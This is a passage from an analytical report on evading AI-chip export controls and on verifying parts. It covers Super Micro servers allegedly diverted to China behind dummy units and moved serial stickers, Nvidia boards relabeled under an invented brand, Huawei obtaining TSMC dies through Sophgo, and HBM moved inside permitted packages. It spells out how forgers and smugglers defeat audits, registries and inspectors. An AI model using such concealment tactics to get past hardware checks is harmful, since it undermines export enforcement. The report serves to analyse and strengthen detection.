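Only the manufacturer can check a certificate against something other than another certificate. It may be able to confirm that a lot code existed, when it made the lot, which package it used and when production ended. Lattice gave this kind of information about L-3's chip, and Xilinx did so about Vasquez's date code.

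The answer may also be impossible to get. Kamath noted that some makers of obsolete parts have left the industry. Others merged, changed their record systems or threw out production data from the 1990s. A missing record could therefore mean either that the lot never existed or that the file didn't survive.

A more basic problem is that forgers can copy a real code from a single genuine part, or from a photograph of one. The manufacturer will then truthfully confirm that it made a lot with that code.

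Suppose that 10% of the lots on offer are counterfeit and that the manufacturer still has records for 95% of the genuine ones. What its answer is worth depends on what forgers do:

| Forgers' practice | Chance that a lot is counterfeit if the code is on record | Chance if there is no record |
|---|---|---|
| Always invent a code | 0% | 69% |
| Copy a real code for 80% of lots | 9% | 31% |
| Always copy a real code | 10.5% | 0% |

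The check works very well against careless forgers, but if forgers always copy real codes, a confirmed code is almost no evidence that a lot is genuine, and every lot the check rejects is genuine. The numbers here are invented, but the check clearly becomes less useful as more forgers copy real codes, which takes no more effort than making them up.

Buyers can learn more from the manufacturer by asking about the physical part as well as its code, as Northrop Grumman did about the dies in its suspect chips. A forger who copies the markings from a genuine part would also have to match the lead frame, die revision and package material the factory used for that lot. Few buyers can get these details for an old product, and checking them usually means opening some of the parts.

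### Signed digital records

Some of these frauds work because paper documents are easy to forge or alter. A digital signature makes that very hard. The manufacturer computes it from the text of the record with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character has been changed. A broker could no longer invent a manufacturer's certificate or change the date on a real one.

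Signatures would have done less against the other frauds. Vasquez's laboratory could have validly signed both versions of its report, because a signature identifies the author but doesn't guarantee that the report is complete. The firms that handled the Fairchild transistors could have signed what they believed to be true. Most importantly, a signed record isn't attached to the part it describes, so a seller can send a valid record with the wrong chips.

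A shared registry of records can limit how often a seller does this. If the registry lists one current owner for each record, a broker can't sell the same certificate to five customers. But a broker who legitimately owns 1,000 genuine chips can sell their record with 1,000 counterfeits to a buyer who checks only the record, and then sell the genuine chips without papers to a buyer who tests them.

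A registry's usefulness also depends on whether it records individual chips or only lots. Most chips carry only a lot code, which thousands of parts share, so a registry would reveal copies only when more parts were claimed under a code than the factory had made. Forgers could pass off many fakes under an old lot's code without exceeding that number, because most of the real chips are in equipment nobody will ever register.

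A serial number for every part is much better, because two genuine parts should never have the same number. But a duplicate is detected only if the owners of both parts check the registry. If one counterfeit shares its number with one genuine part and each owner has a 10% chance of checking, the duplicate is found only 1% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, it is found 25% of the time. A forger who puts one number on nine counterfeits runs a larger risk, about 26% when each owner has a 10% chance of checking, so a careful forger would use each number once. Numbers from scrapped parts would be safer still, because their owners have no reason to check again, and recyclers handle such parts by the ton.

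The factory would have to record something about each part that a forger can't read off the part and reproduce. This could be a measurement of random variation in the material, or a secret key inside the die that the chip can prove it holds. Either would let an inspector test the part against its record. O'Reilly worried that a $2 part could disable a $12 million interceptor, but few manufacturers would pay to measure and register every $2 part. The cost would be easy to justify for an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

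## Dummy AI servers and moved serial numbers

Even if every AI server had a registered serial number, an inspector would still have to check that the number belongs to the machine carrying it. Prosecutors allege that in December 2025, two men prepared for a US government inspection by putting serial-number stickers on fake servers. The indictment, unsealed on March 19, 2026, charges three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers that use Nvidia's AI processors.

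The three are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer." The company is not a defendant. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but no trial has tested the indictment's allegations.

### A customer in Southeast Asia

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had an unnamed Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to the customer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained Nvidia processors that require a license for export to China, and nobody involved had one.

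The customer bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department puts a figure on only part of the diversion to China, at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers. The $510 million is a fifth of the two-year sales total, diverted in about three weeks, or roughly seven times the average pace of sales. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes messages from the indictment in which Liaw urged the customer to speed up before May 13, when new export restrictions were due to start.

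The number of diverted servers is less clear. The Justice Department's announcement quotes an FBI official as saying "hundreds of servers," but *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities." The second wording fits the rest of the case better, since both announcements say the defendants used thousands of replicas to stand in for the missing servers.

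Super Micro's export compliance team became suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, says the team held back shipments and began audits as the customer's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that the customer had enough data-center space for its servers, and arranged for a "friendly" Super Micro auditor to carry out an audit that began in late 2024.

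A commentator told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme. That seems a little harsh, because the compliance team had stopped shipments. A bigger problem was that people who wanted the sales could get the holds lifted and influence the choice of auditor. An outsider could also have checked the leases, for instance by asking the landlord or visiting the data center.

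Selling through a company in a third country was not new. Gerut recounts that Super Micro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, which had gone through a distributor in Dubai. Gerut gives no indication that anyone inspected the distributor's stock, and without inspection replicas would have served no purpose.

### The count of 2,107 servers

Super Micro scheduled a second, stricter audit for August 2025. Sun and Chang allegedly filled the customer's warehouses with dummies, which were non-working copies of Super Micro servers in Super Micro boxes. Sun said the job would need about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. Afterwards, Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

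Gerut reports hundreds of dummies at this audit, and the Justice Department reports thousands overall. It is unclear how many of the 2,107 units were dummies, but most probably were, since prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China.

The auditor may have seen only pictures of the dummy servers. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* that Sun gave photos and videos of the staged servers to one of the compliance auditors, who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the customer had paid for. Because this describes only one of the auditors, another may have been in the warehouses. None of the published accounts mentions anyone opening a machine, switching one on or comparing its serial number with Super Micro's sales records.

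If the auditor was absent, the audit barely tested the replicas, and empty boxes might have passed. But the preparations suggest that Sun and Chang expected a close inspection, or at least wanted to be ready for one.

An auditor should at least have asked why more than two thousand servers were in warehouses when the customer claimed to be buying them for its own use. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers normally wants them running as soon as possible. There could be an innocent explanation, such as an unfinished data center.

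Storage also made it harder to switch the servers on, which was the most useful test. An H200, one of the Nvidia processors in the case, can draw 700 watts, so the eight in a typical server need 5.6 kilowatts at full load, more than an ordinary wall socket can supply. But an auditor could have picked a few machines and had them taken somewhere with enough power. If every unit was a dummy, trying to switch on one would have been enough to find out, just as opening one chip exposes a batch that is entirely counterfeit.

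A count is also of little use unless the auditor knows how many machines there should be. If the customer had spent the whole $2.5 billion on 2,107 servers, each would have cost nearly $1.2 million. Federal agents in New Jersey valued a seizure of 91 boards with eight H200s each, plus other equipment, at about $30.3 million, so the boards were worth less than $333,000 apiece. A complete server costs more than its board, and some of Super Micro's servers had the newer B200 processor, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The customer bought some servers after the audit, and the audit may have covered only part of the earlier purchases. If so, even 2,107 genuine machines would not have accounted for everything the customer had bought.

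### Stickers for the government inspector

In December 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, sent its own inspector to do a post-shipment verification, a check meant to confirm that exported goods are still with the declared buyer.

Prosecutors say the customer's warehouse again contained some of the dummies from August. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Gerut reports that during the inspection Sun posed as "Michael" from the customer's law firm and answered the BIS officer's questions.

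The work on the stickers suggests that Sun expected the officer to compare serial numbers with the export records. That check has the same weakness as comparing a chip's date code with the purchase order, because the customer had bought the real servers and could easily have known their numbers.

The Justice Department does not say where the stickers came from. Someone may have taken them off the genuine servers before those left for China, or printed new ones. Original and newly printed stickers would look the same to an officer who read only the stickers. A number stored in the machine's electronics is harder to move than a sticker, and a remote check of the processors might have exposed the dummies without a visit.

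Prosecutors have not said publicly whether the officer opened a box, looked under a cover or asked to see a machine run, nor have they announced the result of the inspection. The Justice Department calls the staging "an attempt to pass" it. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, writes that the dummies served "to fool" the Commerce Department, but the charges do not establish that the department was fooled. The officer may have noticed something wrong, or investigators may already have known about the dummies. The indictment followed about three months later, which is fast for a case of this size and suggests that the investigation began before the visit.

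The published evidence consists mainly of the defendants' messages and the camera footage. No account credits either inspection with discovering the fraud. The case against Rogelio Vasquez, the California chip broker, also depended heavily on the seller's own messages. Large-scale staging produces more such evidence because it needs workers, drivers and much coordination. But we know only about operations that investigators uncovered, so we can't infer from these cases how often such evidence leads to discovery.

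If the allegations are true, the concealment changed with each new check:

| Check | Alleged response |
|---|---|
| Shipment holds and an audit, from late 2024 | Holds removed, false leases, a "friendly" auditor |
| Stricter company audit, August 2025 | Replicas in three warehouses, entertainment for an auditor |
| Commerce Department visit, December 2025 | The same replicas with changed stickers, a false identity |

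This took only about a year. Unlike the makers of the acetone-resistant chip coating, the defendants did not have to guess what inspectors would do, because two of them worked for the company whose audits they were trying to pass. They also knew when the inspectors were coming. Staging 2,107 units overnight would be very hard, so an unannounced visit might have exposed the fraud even without technical equipment. Super Micro could have required customers to accept such visits as a condition of sale, whereas a US official has no general right to enter a foreign warehouse unannounced.

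### Three defendants, one guilty plea

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).

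| Defendant | Plea | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Guilty to four counts | Sentencing in September 2027 |
| Liaw | Not guilty | Trial in March 2027 |
| Chang | None, has not appeared in court | – |

Sun's four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment charged each defendant with those three, so prosecutors evidently added a fourth charge.

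Sun's plea is strong evidence of a scheme to divert servers. But Sun did not necessarily admit every detail in the indictment, and the plea doesn't prove what Liaw knew about the dummies. Sun's sentencing is due about six months after Liaw's trial, so Sun could testify at the trial before being sentenced.

Super Micro says its employees deceived it. In August 2026 the company announced that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, as Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune. That finding covers only current managers, and Liaw had left the board in March. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the court delayed Liaw's trial because the company had received a grand jury subpoena. The company's response to the subpoena may produce more evidence about who knew what.

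Even if Super Micro's account is right, the company had a conflict of interest as an inspector. The customer it was checking was already its 11th largest in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases, and went on to buy far more. Catching a violation would have cost Super Micro those sales. Chip brokers who tested their own stock had a similar conflict.

### An invented brand for real Nvidia boards

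In New Jersey, smugglers allegedly used false labels for the opposite purpose, to make genuine Nvidia boards look like cheaper, less interesting products. Fox (2025), a BIS special agent, describes the scheme in *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement filed in federal court in Houston. The defendant is Benlin Yuan, president of a Virginia IT company owned by a Beijing firm. This complaint, too, is an accusation, although undercover agents watched some of the events themselves.

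According to Fox, a Hong Kong logistics company and its partners had been buying Nvidia processors through intermediaries in the United States since about November 2023. The intermediaries said the processors were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Thailand, where no license was necessary. One Houston company bought at least $60 million worth between October 2024 and May 2025.

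On May 12, 2025, an undercover agent visited a New Jersey warehouse and found two "engineers" working on Nvidia baseboards, the large circuit boards that hold several AI processors. They were replacing or covering the Nvidia labels with preprinted SANDKYAN labels. One of them told the agent that this was for "export purposes." Agents searched for a company or brand called Sandkyan and found none.

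The boxes also had new labels with serial numbers, QR codes and the description "Adapter Group." Shipping papers for similar exports used words such as "adapter module" and stated that no license was required. The field for the export-control classification was blank.

Labels like these could help get a shipment past an official who reads only the paperwork, but agents in the warehouse saw Nvidia labels on boards that the engineers had not yet relabeled. Someone had put new tape over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. The US company named as the exporter on some of the papers had given the address of a co-working space in Colorado, where nobody had heard of it.

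But the relabeling did have some effect. Because of the changed labels, BIS could not determine the part number or model of 23 of the boards it detained, at least without further tests. Agents could tell only that the boards came from Nvidia.

Some shipments apparently left the country. From March 12 to at least May 13, 2025, the shipping company that handled the exports filed papers for "adapter" goods that listed a freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination. Another set of papers covers 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" sold to the Hong Kong company. Fox believes these were Nvidia processors, which is likely given the same invented brand and description, but agents did not have those goods to examine.

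For a separate batch, an employee of a Shenzhen technology company told one of Yuan's staff to replace the Nvidia labels with false ones. Yuan objected, apparently because the false labels might look suspicious, and the staff member removed the originals without replacing them. An unlabeled board has no false brand for an agent to look up, but the missing label is also a warning sign.

### When the smugglers were the inspectors

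Agents had taken the New Jersey boards, but the people waiting for the boards thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One of these people offered $1 million for their return, on condition that inspectors could check the boards before payment.

Yuan allegedly organized the inspection. On May 27, 2025, six people arrived with photographs of the Nvidia labels and the relabeled boards, and an inventory listing 91 H200 baseboards, 43 A100 modules, 14 cards, 2 complete servers and 29 motherboards. They opened every box, checked that it held the relabeled equipment and counted the contents. The other side sent the money only after these checks. The next morning three trucks came for the goods, and BIS detained everything.

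This was a far better inspection than the one Super Micro's auditor allegedly skipped. The six inspectors still relied on labels and appearance, so a careful replica might have passed. But the engineers who came to the logistics company's warehouses before each shipment had tested the goods, though Fox does not say how. The buyers had a good reason to test the boards because they would lose their money if the boards were fake. An auditor whose employer profits from a sale has much less reason to look for problems.

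The two cases also show why the same label can be strong evidence in one place and weak in another. The smugglers knew which SANDKYAN label belonged on which product because their own people had put it there, but a customs officer who saw the label had nothing to compare it with.

### What is known about the buyers

None of the published charges in the Super Micro case names a buyer in China. The Justice Department refers only to brokers with customers there. It also says the defendants exchanged messages about where in China the servers were to go, so investigators probably know more about the recipients than they have made public.

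Fox's complaint gives more detail about who arranged the purchases, describing a Shenzhen supplier of AI equipment, an affiliated logistics company in Hong Kong and the Beijing IT company that owned Yuan's firm. Fox calls the logistics company the ultimate customer for some of the processors. A logistics company seems more likely to be buying for someone else, though its Shenzhen affiliate sold AI equipment. The payments also passed through front companies, which makes the final users harder to identify.

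The conduct described in both cases is consistent with commercial smuggling for profit. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the aim was to drive sales and generate revenue. The charges do not show that a government planned the replicas or the false brand, though they don't rule out that a government body received some of the hardware. The military risk behind the export controls isn't evidence of who received these machines.

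Prosecutors have alleged further routes in other recent cases. Two US citizens and two Chinese nationals face charges in Florida over exports of Nvidia processors to China, according to MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a notice on a Maryland state website. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three people who allegedly tried to get millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand. Constantin mentions a California man charged around the start of October 2026 with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. Like the counts of counterfeit parts, these charges depend on what investigators detect, so they don't show how much hardware gets through.

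In response to the Super Micro charges, Nvidia said that diverting its products is a losing proposition because it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective." The lack of support must be a disadvantage for buyers in China, though the shops there that rebuild Nvidia's graphics cards may make up for some of it. The claim about enforcement is harder to accept. If the indictment is right, servers worth at least $510 million reached China in about three weeks, and the arrests came ten months later.

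## Huawei's AI chips and the dies obtained through another company

Chinese companies that cannot get smuggled Nvidia servers can buy AI processors from Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company based in Shenzhen. Huawei designs these processors, the Ascend series, but needs the dies made by a foundry, a company that fabricates chips to other companies' designs. Until 2020 Huawei used TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry.

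The United States put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019. In 2020 it also blocked Huawei from getting chips that foreign companies make with US technology (Fortune, 2024). TSMC uses American equipment in its factories, so the ban covered it, and the company says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC die inside.

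TSMC fabricated the die on its own production line, so an inspector who opened the package would have found the silicon that belonged there. If US lawmakers and officials are right, only the customer's identity was false.

### An order from Sophgo

TSMC's records listed the customer as Sophgo, a chip designer from Xiamen, China. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, Sophgo's co-founders reportedly include Micree Zhan, the head of Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. In an August 2026 letter to the US Commerce Department, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) called Sophgo a front company for Huawei. The letter says Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry makes many dies at once, as if they were for its own products.

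The orders date from 2023 and 2024, when Sophgo was not on the blacklist. TSMC could legally make many advanced chips for Chinese companies and needed a US license only for the most powerful ones. It therefore had to judge who the customer was and how powerful the chip was.

A foundry cannot determine who originally developed a design or what it is for, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. The claim is more convincing about the developer than about the purpose, because a foundry needs the complete layout of a die to make it. TSMC therefore knew the chip's size and could have studied its structure. Tom's Hardware itself notes that the design had tens of billions of transistors, which makes it very expensive to develop, and that it came from a little-known company linked to a maker of bitcoin machines.

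In Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report, RAND researcher Lennart Heim says the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. On this view, the design alone was reason enough to refuse the order, even if TSMC did not know Huawei was behind it.

Sophgo sold its own AI chips, so it was plausible that it would submit an AI design. The House committee also says in its letter that a customer could lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications. The published accounts don't explain what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's performance or whether TSMC calculated it independently. If TSMC relied on Sophgo's figures, it made the same mistake as a buyer who trusts a broker's certificate, even though it had much better evidence in the chip's layout.

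TSMC had also made the dies for Huawei's first Ascend processor, from 2019 until the ban. Comparing the old layout with Sophgo's might have revealed a resemblance, depending on how much of the design Huawei had changed.

### What the teardown could prove

According to Asia Times, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to find out who made the components, reported on a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 card on October 9, 2024. The card carried an Ascend 910B, a processor with a main die that does the AI calculations, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a silicon base that connects them. TechInsights attributed the main die to TSMC. Analysts can often tell which foundry made a die by examining it under an electron microscope, because each foundry's process gives transistors and wiring characteristic shapes and dimensions.

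The teardown showed that TSMC had made the die, but not for which customer. TSMC had legally made Ascend dies until September 2020, so this one could in principle have come from old stock. The link to Sophgo came from two people who told Reuters that the die matched a chip TSMC had made for that company. TSMC's own records were essential to establishing the link, just as Xilinx's records had been in the case of the date code that never existed.

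Taiwan News reports that TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have ended up with a restricted company or in its products. TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) made the teardown public on October 22. TSMC's statement that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020 may be true in the literal sense that it shipped the dies to another company.

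In TMTPOST's *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions*, Sophgo says it has never had "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei." Bitmain also issued a denial. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Sophgo said it had given TSMC evidence that it had nothing to do with the matter. Sophgo has a reasonable argument, since Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced processes and had a lot to lose if a related company deceived TSMC. But the denial does not explain how a chip that matched Sophgo's order got into Huawei's processor. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, which was an administrative decision, not a court finding.

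TechInsights found TSMC dies in multiple samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that every 910C and every 910B, its predecessor, that TechInsights, the US government and others had acquired contained TSMC dies. These findings count against an earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, which says that the Chinese foundry SMIC makes the dies for both chips and that Huawei deceived TSMC into producing only the original Ascend 910 die. Huawei certainly uses SMIC dies as well, and a handful of samples cannot establish what share of the dies each foundry made.

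### Two million dies or three

There are three main estimates of how many dies Huawei got through another company. The lowest is in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

| Source | Estimate | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | More than 2 million | Unnamed government officials |
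| Heim, April 2025 | Nearly 3 million | Dies matching the design Sophgo ordered |
| Patel and colleagues, April 2025 | 2.9 million | SemiAnalysis's own estimates, with wafer purchases of about $500 million |

The figures are compatible, because "more than 2 million" includes 2.9 million, but they are not fully independent. Heim commented on drafts of the CSIS report, and the $500 million figure in the House committee's letter comes from SemiAnalysis. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, an interview from around the same time, Patel said the wafer purchases exceeded $500 million but that he had not been able to validate this personally. If the officials were right, two million therefore seems a fairly safe minimum, and the higher number is plausible but harder to check.

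A later SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), allows a rough check. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecasts 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. A 910B has one main die and a 910C has two, so these shipments would need 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, some of them from SMIC. With 2.9 million from TSMC, Huawei would have had at least 700,000 left at the end of 2025. This fits the article's September 2025 forecast that the stock would last up to nine more months. But both sets of numbers come from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement shows only that the firm's estimates are consistent.

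CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived when Huawei's suppliers combined the dies and memory in one package. At that rate, if Huawei put all the TSMC dies into 910Cs, it would get about 750,000 processors from 2 million dies, or 1.1 million from 2.9 million. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a trained model, but is unattractive for training one. The processors would therefore be equivalent to roughly 450,000 to 650,000 H100s for running models.

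Huawei would have struggled to make that many dies in China. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, and that only 16 of them were fully functional when SMIC made them. It also estimates that SMIC was producing about 20,000 wafers a month with its comparable process. At that rate, 2 million good dies would have taken SMIC's entire output for more than six months, and 2.9 million would have taken nine. SMIC also had to make Huawei's phone chips.

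Detection came too late to keep the dies from Huawei. If the first order was placed in 2023, the teardown came nine to 21 months later. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo in the same month as the teardown, so practically all of the 2 to 3 million dies must have left its factories by then. CSIS's officials said Huawei had all of them. The discovery prevented further deliveries under Sophgo's name, but no dies were recovered.

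The discovery also depended on Huawei selling the cards. TechInsights could not have examined a processor that Huawei kept in its own data centers, and the published accounts do not suggest that TSMC had noticed anything before October 2024.

TSMC's penalty is still undecided. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so the maximum for $500 million of wafers is the $1 billion reported in many headlines. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined" this amount, but the Commerce Department had taken no public action, and in August 2026 the House committee's letter still described the penalty as potential. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate settled for $300 million after shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. A fine in the same proportion to the value of the wafers would be about $136 million.

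### Memory inside permitted packages

The TSMC dies were useless for AI without HBM, and China could not yet make much of it. Each 910C needs eight stacks, going by SemiAnalysis's figures. On December 2, 2024, the United States announced controls on HBM sales to China and required full compliance by the end of the month. But Bloomberg had reported the plan in August, so Chinese buyers had months to stock up. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung alone had sent China 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Most of this was probably legal, but CSIS's sources thought some of Huawei's purchases might have gone through shell companies.

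The controls covered HBM sold separately, but a chip that already contained HBM could still go to China if its computing performance stayed under a limit. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis alleged that several companies had used this exception. It said that CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's HBM in Greater China, supplied memory to Faraday, a chip design company. Faraday had a third company, SPIL, package the memory beside a cheap logic die, then shipped the result to China, where a buyer could remove the memory.

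The parts of this account rest on very different evidence:

| Claim | Support in SemiAnalysis's articles |
|---|---|
| CoAsia's revenue rose steeply in 2025, just after the controls began | CoAsia's own figures |
| CoAsia, Faraday and SPIL handled the memory in this order | Stated as fact, without a named source |
| The packages used weak, low-temperature solder so that the memory would come off easily | Inference, marked "we think" |
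| Chinese companies removed the memory and used it in AI chips | Stated as a possibility |
| The trade later stopped | Belief, based on revenue returning to normal |

The revenue figures show that CoAsia sold much more, but they don't show what happened to the goods, and another large memory order would have had the same effect on revenue. A laboratory could test the claim about the solder by doing a teardown and measuring the solder's melting point. An inspector could check the September article's description of the packaged chips as "non-functional" by switching one on. If the logic die did nothing, a package full of expensive memory would be hard to explain as a product.

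SemiAnalysis's account quotes no reply from Samsung, CoAsia, Faraday or SPIL. ChinaTalk repeats the account in its interview with Patel but adds no independent evidence. The accusation still comes from only one firm, and although it is specific enough to investigate, it has too little support to treat as established.

The two SemiAnalysis articles also describe the controls differently. The April article treats HBM2E, the generation of memory in the packages, as banned. The September article says the controls applied to anything more advanced than HBM2E. If that were correct, the companies could have shipped these stacks openly and had no reason to package them. The September wording is probably a mistake, but whether the trade was legal depends on the exact limit.

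SemiAnalysis calls the exports "technically allowed," which may be right about the package itself. But Huawei was still on the Entity List, so an exporter who knew that the memory was going to Huawei would probably have needed a license whatever the package contained. A border inspector could not have determined whether the exporter needed one by examining the goods, because the papers would have accurately declared a logic die with HBM. The package changed the legal category of the memory without having to conceal anything, unlike in die recovery, where the new package hides the die's past.

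The route cannot have been Huawei's main source of memory if SemiAnalysis's totals are right. Of the 13 million stacks in those totals, at most 1.6 million arrived by any means other than direct delivery from Samsung, enough for 200,000 910Cs. TechInsights found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910Cs it took apart, but Huawei could have bought the same stacks before the controls, so the finding does not show how the memory got there. Traces of earlier solder on a stack would be better evidence that someone had removed it from another package.

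### Huawei and the Chinese state

Huawei describes itself as a private company owned by its employees through a trade union committee. Critics reply that the Communist Party leads China's official trade unions, so employee ownership on paper is weak evidence of who controls the company. Ownership alone would not show whether a company is acting for the government, since a private company can do so and a state-owned one can break the law just to make money.

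There is better evidence of state support. According to CSIS, the party's Central Office ordered government agencies and many state-owned enterprises to replace all foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to sell them Ascend processors when the 2020 ban interrupted its supply. CSIS's industry sources called Huawei highly influential with the government. In February 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that breakthroughs by Huawei and its partners had eased earlier worries about China's lack of advanced chips. Ren also said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China more than 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. SemiAnalysis reports that Beijing later asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, the component Huawei most lacked.

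None of this shows that the state planned the Sophgo orders. CSIS writes that illegal activity by Chinese chip companies frequently has the government's active support, but it names no official who ordered, financed or approved this operation. Huawei didn't need government money to pay for the orders. SemiAnalysis estimates that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, nearly 15 times the reported value of Sophgo's wafers. Huawei also had a commercial motive, since Nvidia took in $17 billion from Chinese customers in its fiscal year ending in January 2025.

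heise online reports that Huawei has denied ever bringing the Ascend 910B to market. This is hard to reconcile with the 910B that TechInsights found on a Huawei card, unless Huawei meant that it sells cards and servers, not separate chips. Huawei, which has strong state support, most likely evaded the controls for its own business, in a way that also served the government's plans. Direct state involvement is possible but unproven.

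### Closing the foundry route

Soon after the case became public, in November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China AI chips made with 7-nanometer or more advanced processes. Lower numbers refer to newer generations of manufacturing technology. In January 2025 the department issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which Alper, reporting for Reuters, describes as a response to the Sophgo revelations. The rule required foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometer or newer process was a restricted AI chip, unless the customer was on a list of approved designers or the order met another exception.

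The rule made it harder to lie successfully, because unknown customers no longer got the benefit of the doubt. TSMC also became more careful and dropped PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after an internal investigation. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025). TSMC nevertheless warned in its annual report that it could not guarantee full compliance.

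The US rule soon had a legal problem because it relied on a worldwide license requirement in another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), argued in a July 2026 letter that this had reopened the loophole Huawei used. The Republican chairman of the House committee saw more of a risk than an actual gap. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and the other foundries were still following the rule, but one could start to interpret it differently.

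It is uncertain whether Huawei kept getting TSMC chips in the meantime. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis mentioned a rumor about a second intermediary but could not verify it. By September, its analysts believed Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and a server processor. They believed the processor was made with a 5-nanometer process, more advanced than the one used for the Ascend dies. The House Select Committee on China also found in a report that Chinese firms use shell companies to evade foundries' checks.

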